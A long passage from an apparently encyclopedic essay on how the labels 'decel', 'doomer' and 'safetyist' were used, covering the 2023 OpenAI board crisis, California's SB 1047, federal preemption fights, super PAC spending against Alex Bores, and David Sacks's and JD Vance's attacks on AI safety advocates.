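Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* described "safetyists", "decels" and "doomers" as names for a "panic-oriented" class of people, but acknowledged that not every OpenAI director belonged to it.

A source told The Free Press that almost all the employees who threatened to leave had an e/acc mindset. But Murati and Sutskever also signed the staff letter, even though later testimony showed that they had supplied much of the case against Altman. People could sign to keep the company together, whatever they thought about how fast AI should be developed.

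### Emmett Shear, a "doomer" in charge

At the time, the board's choice of Shear was probably the best evidence for the theory. Vice introduced him as a self-professed doomer, and Solana called him "a committed thoughtful AI doomer". Axios reported that he put the chance of AI becoming an existential risk at between 5 and 50 per cent.

Shear had argued for slowing AI down. In September 2023 he wrote that if development was now at a speed of 10, a pause would reduce it to 0, and he would prefer 1 or 2. He also applied two of the hostile words to himself. In July he called himself an AI safetyist and a techno-optimist, and in August he wrote that he was a doomer but "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building an AI with human-level abilities. On 18 November, the day before his appointment, he posted a chart describing a doomer as someone who wants to slow research that makes AI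 more capable, and a safetyist as someone who wants regulation to make AI safe and unbiased.

Shear's appointment shows that the directors were willing to hire someone who wanted AI slowed, but not that they dismissed Altman for going too fast. On taking the job, Shear wrote that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he wouldn't have accepted the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. His statements aren't conclusive, since a company can sell its existing models while slowing work on the next ones, and Shear had not been on the board when it voted. He planned to hire an independent investigator to find out what had happened. He left after about 72 hours, and Taylor (2023), in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*, reported that he was "deeply pleased" by the outcome, which would be surprising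 if he had been on the side that lost.

### What the directors and the law firm said

An early denial appears in Solana's own article, which quotes Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, telling staff that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and came from a breakdown in communication. Solana joked that the board must have acted because Altman was "a bad texter". At the end of November, Toner (2023) announced her resignation and wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She said they had been concerned about their ability to supervise the company.

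In December, Helen Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the issue had been trust and not AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. She also explained her remark that letting OpenAI collapse would be "consistent with the mission", which critics had used against her. She had made it in reply to what she considered intimidation by a company lawyer. The mission was to make AI benefit humanity, and a non-profit's director can reasonably put that ahead of the firm's survival. She also made the remark after Altman's dismissal, so it is poor evidence of why the board dismissed him.

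A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that a loss of trust between the directors and Altman had led to his dismissal, not concerns about product safety, security or "the pace of development". It also found that the directors had acted within their powers but hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

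OpenAI had an interest in a finding that its products had not frightened its board, and it published only a summary of the review. But Toner and McCauley, who had good reason to dispute a review that favored Altman, gave a similar reason for dismissing him. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024), they accused him of "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight". In May 2024 Toner gave an example, reported in Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, which a director could object to whether she wanted AI to go faster or slower.

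### Sutskever's memo and the trial

Better evidence came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* describes a 52-page memo he had sent to the three independent directors before the dismissal. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear".

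Sutskever wrote the memo in private, before there was a public controversy, so he could have told the directors if he wanted Altman out for moving too fast. The published testimony about the memo instead concerns Altman's honesty and management. Sutskever had also been considering replacing Altman for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", so the idea can't have begun with the product event eleven days before the dismissal.

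His testimony is much weaker evidence that the accusations were true. Most of his screenshots came from Murati, and he did not check her accounts with several of the people involved because, he said, it "didn't occur to me". He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

Some of his testimony fits the accelerationists' theory better. He said that over the weekend of the crisis the directors discussed merging with Anthropic and letting its leaders run OpenAI, and he remembered Toner being the most supportive. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, but the discussions were brief and came after the vote. Toner disputes his account. Marketing AI Institute quotes her as saying that she did not arrange the call and that the other directors did not support a merger in the way he remembered.

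McCauley told the jury in May 2026 that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury also heard Murati describe Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). OpenAI won the case (KTVU, *Live updates*), but the claims concerned its charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right to distrust Altman.

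### How safety came into it

The three directors who have explained their decision all say they distrusted Altman. None gives a wish to slow AI as a reason, and the law firm ruled it out, but safety was one of the subjects on which they thought they could not trust him. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, though he admitted he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

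Suppose a hospital's governors dismiss its director because they believe she misreported infection rates. They want figures they can believe, which a governor who wanted more operations would also need. Their concern about infections doesn't mean they want the hospital to perform fewer operations.

Fear of AI may still have made the directors less forgiving. McCauley said that doubts about the board's oversight were growing when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Someone who thinks a company may build a dangerous machine has more reason than most to insist that its chief executive be truthful. This is the most plausible part of the effective altruist explanation, though Khosla and Solana claimed much more than this.

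### "Decel" in the newspapers

Toner's denial had little effect on how journalists told the story. On 7 December Fortune (2023) printed it alongside Khosla's accusation, but still wrote that effective altruism's caution about AGI "appeared to be at the core of the clash". Five days later Khosla repeated to Fortune (2023) that the directors had been "applying the wrong religion". Quillette was more sceptical, and on 18 December called the story of "decelerationists" voting against "accelerationists" one of the "more lurid accounts".

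The crisis gave journalists a reason to explain "decel" to people who had never seen it on Twitter. Noah Smith had already explained it to his newsletter's readers in October. On 17 December, Newsio (2023) used the crisis to introduce a debate "known within tech circles as e/acc vs. decels". It dated the debate to 2021, although the e/acc founders didn't invent their name until 2022.

General newspapers were explaining the word "decel" before the end of the year. On 26 December the Gulf Times (2023) wrote that "anyone who is standing in the way of progress is a decel". Fortune's definition that month had attributed this judgment to accelerationists, but the Gulf Times did not say whose opinion it was and so presented the insult as a plain description.

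## Legislative and election fights over AI, 2024 to 2026

When accelerationists began lobbying, they mostly kept the word "decel" to social media. In manifestos, press releases and campaign statements they attacked panic, bureaucracy and threats to American leadership, though some of them still wrote about "doomers" and "safetyists" elsewhere. No count exists of the three words in the Congressional Record or in hearing transcripts, so it is unknown how often members of Congress used them in their official work.

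### Effective altruists in Washington

Critics in Washington were using the word "cult" before accelerationists had a lobby group there. Around the end of 2023, Politico published *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a report on effective altruists who had found jobs in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a "cult" and said its members could often be recognized because they went by three initials, as Sam Bankman-Fried did. Another biosecurity researcher, speaking anonymously, described "an epic infiltration".

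Weeks earlier, Verdon had accused effective altruists of infiltrating OpenAI, but most of these critics were not accelerationists. Many wanted lawmakers to spend more time on harms AI already causes, such as racial bias. Connell also said that her superiors at a Johns Hopkins research center had pressed staff to study global catastrophes because Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, would pay for it. The center replied that its work on such threats began long before the first grant.

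Politico's evidence about money was stronger than the initials, which prove nothing. Open Philanthropy had paid for staff in congressional offices, including all three Senate offices that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had asked to look into AI. It had also given more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Senators ought to know who pays their advisers, and a senator whose advisers all worry about extinction may hear too little about anything else.

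"Infiltration" suggests that the advisers hid what they wanted, but another anonymous researcher complained of the opposite, "having that messaging constantly in your face". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman whom campaigners had lobbied at a film screening, told Politico that he thought people who talk about existential threats believe what they are saying. He questioned their priorities without calling them cultists, wondering why so few of them also asked him to regulate facial recognition.

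Outside a House hearing room that December, Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the movement, answered the critics. He objected to the dismissive phrase "believe this stuff" and asked whether it meant believing that pandemics can be bad. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, recalled that people had dismissed its work on pandemics as speculative until Covid arrived. The pandemic example shows that a warning about something unprecedented can be right, but it doesn't show that the warning about AI is right.

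Because of the association, Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of complex systems at Delft University of Technology, had already stopped wanting to describe his work as "AI safety". He said "it's a tainted word now".

### The Alliance for the Future

In early 2024 accelerationists got their own Washington lobby group, the Alliance for the Future, which had close ties to e/acc. Verdon sat on its board, according to Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, and its founder, Chau, published its manifesto in his newsletter.

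The manifesto contains none of the three words. Chau wrote about "techno-pessimists", "escalating panic" and "techno-nihilists", whom he defined as people who think only about their fears of technology and ignore its benefits. "Techno-nihilist" means much the same as "decel", but a congressional aide who has never used Twitter can understand it.

Chau was much blunter when he wrote for himself. In a response to *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that includes a scenario in which AI kills almost everyone, he referred to "AI Doomers" and called the scenario "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality". He also used "safetyist" in City Journal, a policy magazine, writing that the history of innovation gives "reason to doubt the safetyists". His main argument there was that research in every field eventually gets harder and slows down, and that AI research was already doing so. That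 claim is testable, and later evidence has counted against it.

The Alliance's manifesto also contains a serious case against regulating AI as such. Chau argued that AI is a set of statistical methods most companies will soon use, so a department for AI would be like a department for the whole economy. He thought the law should punish fraud or identity theft whatever tool the criminal used, as it already does with email. He also argued that licences would protect established companies from new ones. Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, would in his view let people without much money build on work that cost tens of millions of dollars, and let outsiders find security flaws.

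Punishing the act works well for fraud, but punishing it or making companies pay for the damage comes too late for a catastrophe. This is why governments control explosives as well as punishing bombers. Chau's comparison with cars also weakens his argument, since drivers need a licence and manufacturers have to meet safety standards before anyone has crashed. He also wrongly claimed that the United States bans nuclear energy, which supplies nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

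### California's SB 1047

The Alliance soon joined a fight in California over SB 1047, a bill that Democratic state senator Scott Wiener had introduced. It would have required companies to write and follow a safety plan for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules, especially if a model helped cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

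In its appeal to supporters, the Alliance warned of an "unaccountable Frontier Model Division" with "police powers" that could jail developers "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Transformer called these claims false. The early text created a small state office with that name and required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they had complied. Someone who deliberately lied to the state might therefore have faced prosecution, but doing research would not have been a crime. Chau also said that legislators had "fast tracked" the bill, which Wiener denied. In August 2024 Wiener dropped both the office and the perjury clause.

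These claims did not use words like "decel" or "doomer", but they misled people more than an insult would have. Readers can tell that "doomer" is an insult, but they may take a claim about police powers as a fact about the bill. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* alleged that Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, had masterminded a wider campaign against the bill, which was also full of false claims.

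Transformer's article about Chau mostly lists offensive things he had written about women and black people. Those remarks may be a good reason not to work with him, but they aren't evidence about whether SB 1047 would have jailed researchers, which depends on the text of the bill.

Better objections came from people who weren't especially close to e/acc. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement on 16 August. Many developers were particularly worried about open models. A company can't shut down copies of a model that strangers have downloaded, so it may stop releasing the model if it might have to pay for what they do with those copies. Small companies and university researchers would then lose models they depend on, even though the bill placed no duties on them directly.

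Wiener replied that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He had amended it so that the requirement to be able to shut down a model applied only to copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would become responsible for the result. These changes dealt with much of the objection, but a company would still have had to guess how a court might judge its decision to release a model. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should write such rules. Wiener said he would prefer that too, but Congress had not done it.

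The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based only on their cost, not on whether people used them for anything risky, and that it left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Opponents, by contrast, had warned that the bill would burden small developers.

### Attempts to stop states from regulating AI

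In 2025 the industry turned to federal preemption, in which the federal government overrides or forbids state laws on a subject. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and the Senate considered a version that tied a similar ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. In December Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though a president can't repeal a state law by order.

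The case for preemption is that companies sell the same model in every state, and fifty sets of rules could cost them a lot in legal fees, which a large laboratory can afford more easily than a start-up can. For example, California and New York both passed laws on advanced AI in 2025, but California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours. A company can obey both by reporting within 72 hours, but it has to know about each rule. The strictest state also ends up setting the rule for everyone, even though voters in Ohio, for instance, have no say in what New York requires.

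Supporters of state laws, many of them conservatives, answered that the ban would have removed the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed taking the ban out, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on the use of musicians' voices. The American Affairs essay that rejects safetyism but supports age limits raises similar concerns.

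Preemption is also hard to reconcile with e/acc's founding argument for variety, which Verdon had illustrated with the American states' different pandemic policies. A national ban on state AI laws would prevent states from experimenting with AI policy in the same way. An accelerationist could reply that the variety that matters is among companies, and that laws from fifty legislatures can only reduce it. That is true only if no state will discover a useful rule, which is hard to know before any state has tried one.

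Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), set up an offshoot called Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported in October that the offshoot would spend millions of dollars on advertisements for federal rather than state regulation of AI.

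Its director, Nathan Leamer, used harsher language on Twitter. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held an online discussion about the existential threat of AI with two American safety advocates and two experts from Chinese institutions. Leamer wrote that Sanders had let members of "CCP-controlled organizations" into "his anti innovation party", and he shared a post that accused the senator of "endorsing America's surrender to China", according to the newsletter NonZero. ("CCP" is the Chinese Communist Party.) The same week he gave a quote for a New York Post column on "AI doomerism" by Lydia Moynihan. She described a coalition of socialists, Hollywood unions, organizers of the 6 January protests and Chinese officials who wanted to slow American AI "under the guise of saving humanity".

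By then "doomerism" had appeared in a widely read newspaper, and the motive attributed to doomers had changed. Andreessen had at least thought the true believers sincere. Moynihan's phrase "under the guise of" suggests that doomers don't mean what they say, and Leamer's posts suggest that they are disloyal. NonZero compared this to McCarthyism, while granting that Leamer had not tried to get anyone fired. The argument about China deserves a better hearing than he gave it. Sanders wanted to pause building data centers until Congress passed safeguards, and even NonZero admitted that companies could build them abroad. If that is the problem, an agreement with China is one way around it, and someone has to talk to Chinese experts to find out whether China would accept one.

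The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs the industry watchdog the Midas Project, connected Build American AI with two Twitter accounts on apparently opposite sides. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, @JonathanDoomer, pretended to be one of them and posted violent messages, including a picture of an assault rifle. If the group did pay for both accounts, it paid for both the mockery of doomers and the impersonation of a violent one, but a connection doesn't show who approved the posts. Johnston had earlier found that a contractor for the group was using fake AI journalists to attack critics, and Leading the Future said an outside supplier had done it without its knowledge.

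### Leading the Future against Alex Bores

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million, and Fortune (2025) named Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among its backers. It promised to follow the approach to regulation taken by David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. In a press release reprinted by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group said its mission was to keep the United States "the global leader in AI". It said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China to overtake America.

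The super PAC's first big target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, a month after the super PAC announced its campaign against him.

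In that announcement, Leading the Future said it would oppose candidates who "play political games with the future of American leadership", according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. This accuses Bores of opportunism, which is nearly the opposite of belonging to a doomer cult, since a cultist would stick to the doctrine even if it lost votes. Politicians are often accused of opportunism, and voters can understand the charge without having heard of effective altruism.

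The group's advertisements moved even further from the argument about AI. One attacked Bores over immigration enforcement while federal raids and a fatal shooting by immigration agents in Minnesota were leading the news. Bores had once worked for Palantir, a software company that supplies the immigration agency. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, gave money to Leading the Future. In *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders, said that immigration was "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that the group would "run the campaign that's most effective". He evidently thought that attacking Bores over immigration would work better than calling him a doomer.

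Adam Billen of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, thought Leading the Future mainly wanted to frighten other politicians. In his view, an earlier advertisement had made clear that Bores was being targeted for regulating AI, and the one about immigration showed that anyone else who tried would be attacked too. Bores agreed. A week before the vote, he wrote in *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, that the result would show other politicians "whether AI can be checked at all" (Bores, 2026).

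Some of the slang may have reached voters. Bores's campaign complained that the super PAC had taken grievances from "tech Twitter" and mailed them to people who had never heard the word "doomer", and that it had tried out the phrase "effective accelerationism" on Democrats on the Upper East Side. The campaign was joking and had reason to make its opponents look odd, so this is weak evidence of what the leaflets said. But it shows that his staff thought the vocabulary would put voters off the people who used it.

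Bores lost narrowly on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores, while groups that favor regulation had spent more than $18 million supporting him, including about $12 million from Public First Action, a network with ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's role could fit the image of Baptists and bootleggers, but by then AI companies or their investors were paying for both sides. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million to help Lasher. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* described the race as the second most expensive House primary on record.

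Every side spent so much money that nobody can say whether the advertisements about Bores decided the race. Lasher, the winner, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on data centers, so the result was hardly a vote against regulating AI. Fortune (2026) reported that on the night he won, Lasher told both groups of AI donors that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, said it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, thought Bores's allies were making excuses for a defeat.

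The super PAC did not mention Bores in its statement that night. It said it supported "strong and smart guardrails" on AI, wording that Bores could have used in his own campaign.

Leading the Future had backed candidates in nearly 30 races by then, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), but it became more cautious afterwards. It received no new donations between July and September, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge attributed a change of tactics among the AI super PACs to a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Most of the Republicans they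 supported in November lost, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

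## Vice President Vance and David Sacks, 2025

The White House joined the argument before the super PACs took it to voters. JD Vance criticized worry about AI safety in a speech in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after he became vice president. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, continued the criticism on Twitter for the rest of the year. They focused mainly on who gained from the worry and, by November, on who funded it. Neither said much about the guilt, despair or lack of self-discipline that the speakers of March 2023 had seen in decels.

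### "Hand-wringing about safety"

Vance told a summit of governments and technology companies on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". Britain had hosted the first of these meetings in 2023 and named it the AI Safety Summit.

In his speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vance complained about excessive caution without using the words "decel", "safetyist" or "doomer", according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). At conferences on new technology, he said, "our response is to be too self-conscious, too risk averse". He later said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", a line that The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* quotes above its own transcript. He thought that countries would win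 it by building power plants and chip factories.

Hand-wringing means worrying without doing anything useful. Vance was describing the supposed safetyist's timidity, but more politely, and he included himself by saying "our". His contrast between safety and building is weak, though, because engineers who build power plants spend much of their time on safety without being accused of hand-wringing.

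Vance also suggested a different motive. He said the people who demand the most aggressive regulation are very often those "who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". When a huge company asks for safety rules, he argued, politicians should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. Andreessen's essay calls such companies bootleggers. This motive conflicts with the picture of hand-wringing, because a company that wants to shut out its competitors isn't frightened. Vance's question is sensible to ask about any particular rule, but it doesn't apply to the professors who signed the letters of 2023, because they had no market to protect.

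Vance never mentioned extinction or AI that acts against its makers' wishes. The European laws he criticized deal with online content and privacy. He closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, and compared AI to weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty in the right ones. The people most worried about AI fear a system that nobody can control, whoever owns it. The story doesn't address that fear, because a sword does nothing until somebody picks it up.

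R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, written by a supporter on the day of the speech, welcomed the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of cautious European regulation. That fairly describes most of the speech, but Vance added near the end that this "doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window".

### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

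Sacks was an early executive at PayPal and later ran a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. Journalists called him the White House's AI and crypto "czar". In August 2025 he wrote in a long Twitter post that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) summarized the post under four headings.

Sacks wrote that the doomers had expected one company's model to start improving itself and leave every competitor behind. Instead, he argued, five American companies kept overtaking one another, and their best models scored about the same on tests. Open models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, so no single company could control the technology. Start-ups were finding plenty of work adapting general models to particular jobs. He wrote that "AI models are still at zero" at choosing their own goals,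 and that people were still in charge because models needed detailed instructions and somebody had to check the results.

The August post is the best thing Sacks wrote on the subject, because it addresses what the doomers predicted rather than why they predicted it. His point about competition counts against the scenario in which one machine suddenly takes over, but it is much less reassuring about other dangers. Closely matched companies have a reason to skimp on testing, which was one of the concerns raised in the pause letter. And if five companies each built a system they could not control, the fact that the systems were equally capable would do little to reduce the danger.

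Sacks also answered warnings that were mostly about the future by describing the present. He called the situation "right now" "Goldilocks", neither too hot nor too cold, but few people who feared superintelligent AI had said it would arrive by August 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought this judgment would look premature to people inside a leading laboratory, since AI might learn to improve itself. The claim about instructions and checking also became outdated quickly, as models came to do longer tasks with less help.

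### The accusation against Anthropic

Two months later, Sacks moved from doomers' predictions to why a company might encourage doomers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published a speech in his newsletter, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He described modern AI systems as so complex that "we can neither fully explain or predict" what happens inside them, and called this "inherently very scary". As 404 Media reported, he compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

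On 14 October Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes rules to its own advantage, often to keep out competitors. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening the public to get laws that would hurt smaller companies.

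Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said that the company would prefer one national standard to a patchwork of state laws but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. It had therefore supported SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic, whose own revenue was running at $7 billion a year, had proposed an early version of that exemption.

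The exemption is good evidence against the charge as Sacks made it, because a company that wanted to crush start-ups with paperwork would be unlikely to suggest exempting them. Amodei's other argument, that Anthropic would be foolish to harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them are its customers, is weaker. Those customers mostly build products on Claude, Anthropic's model, and Anthropic could still want to harm start-ups that train their own models to compete with it.

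The charge would be stronger if it concerned Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic published safety procedures before California required it to, so the law gave it less work than it gave a competitor that had never written any down. The law may also have supported Anthropic's reputation for being careful, which helps it sell to cautious customers. But a company can benefit from a rule in these ways and still believe in it.

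Sacks's claim about the states was exaggerated. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back SB 53. Anthropic had also opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, but nearly every senator had voted to remove that ban, many for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

Albergotti believed Anthropic's fear was genuine. After years of weighing what companies told him, he wrote that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and that the accusation that they were was convenient for accelerationists in the White House and some of Anthropic's competitors. He also reported that Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears AI, agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried, but thought this made the company hypocritical, because its work made building AI look acceptable for everyone else.

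### When an official uses the word

The dispute soon became partisan. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex". He argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had long been allies of the left and were angry at losing influence, and he accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. When Reid Hoffman, an investor and prominent Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", Sacks described Hoffman as the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump.

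Krishnan's point about California is part of the ordinary case for preemption, and it would be just as true if the California law's supporters were all Republicans. Few participants were disinterested. Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman, ran a rival laboratory, xAI.

Criticism from a government official, unlike an insult from a Twitter account, also carries a risk of federal scrutiny. Bloomberg suggested that Sacks's attacks had encouraged such scrutiny of Anthropic. Sacks replied that "nothing could be further from the truth", and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. He said the company had deliberately presented itself as the administration's enemy.

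Whatever Sacks intended, Anthropic had good reason to take his remarks seriously, because it had a $200 million agreement with the Department of War. A company that sells to the government cannot ignore the president's adviser as easily as a professor whom Andreessen calls a doomer can ignore Andreessen. Much of Amodei's statement lists ways the company had helped or praised the administration. To answer claims that Anthropic's models were politically biased, he cited research from a conservative think tank. He also quoted a recent remark by Vance that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and said it "perfectly captures our view". *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that in December Amodei was still trying to repair the relationship, meeting officials and senators in Washington.

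### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November Sacks extended the accusation from one company to a network, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in a Twitter post. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) described this as an alleged $1 billion plot. The phrase recalls President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the "military-industrial complex", the armed forces and weapons makers whose combined influence he feared. Sacks's version suggests that an organized group needs the public to stay afraid.

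Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic. She had spent years mapping hundreds of organizations that work on existential risk from AI, including university laboratories, think tanks, campaign groups and blogs. She traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, the foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The others included Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried.

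She put the total at half a billion dollars since 2014 in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's panic about AI. She later explained on Twitter that her two summaries of the data, which gave totals of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Including it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, preserves the post.

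The institute received its $665 million from Buterin in 2021 as a gift of cryptocurrency, so the total adds money that one charity took in to grants that others paid out. Even so, a few donors clearly have supplied a large share of the money for this work. If ten organizations sign a letter to Congress and one foundation funds seven of them, a senator who doesn't know this may think that ten groups reached the same view independently.

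Calling the billion dollars "propaganda money", as Sacks did, is a much bigger step, because much of it paid for research, including technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. Some grants fit his description better. Weiss-Blatt (2026) reported in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk. But that is 0.05% of a billion dollars, and showing how much the donors spent on persuasion would require going through the grants to separate the campaigns from the research. Over eleven years, a billion dollars averages about $90 million a year, slightly less than Leading the Future started with for politics alone.

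Sacks argued that the donors had changed the American debate by paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's donations, so the poll cannot show what caused the gap.

Open Philanthropy told Fortune that much of its work was meant to speed up science and technology, because they had "drastically improved human well-being". It said that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that the work it supported was nonpartisan. Its statement did not address Weiss-Blatt's point about how few donors there were.

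Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, did address the map. He thought the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt made it sound. Organizations with the same donor may use the same phrases without anyone coordinating them. Those on the map also disagree about a good deal; some want a pause, while others help AI companies with their research. Weiss-Blatt had told Fortune that this was "not a grassroots movement" but a "top down one". A month later she acknowledged an exception, a small protest group called Stop AI, which she described as a loose organization of volunteers without other groups' rich donors.

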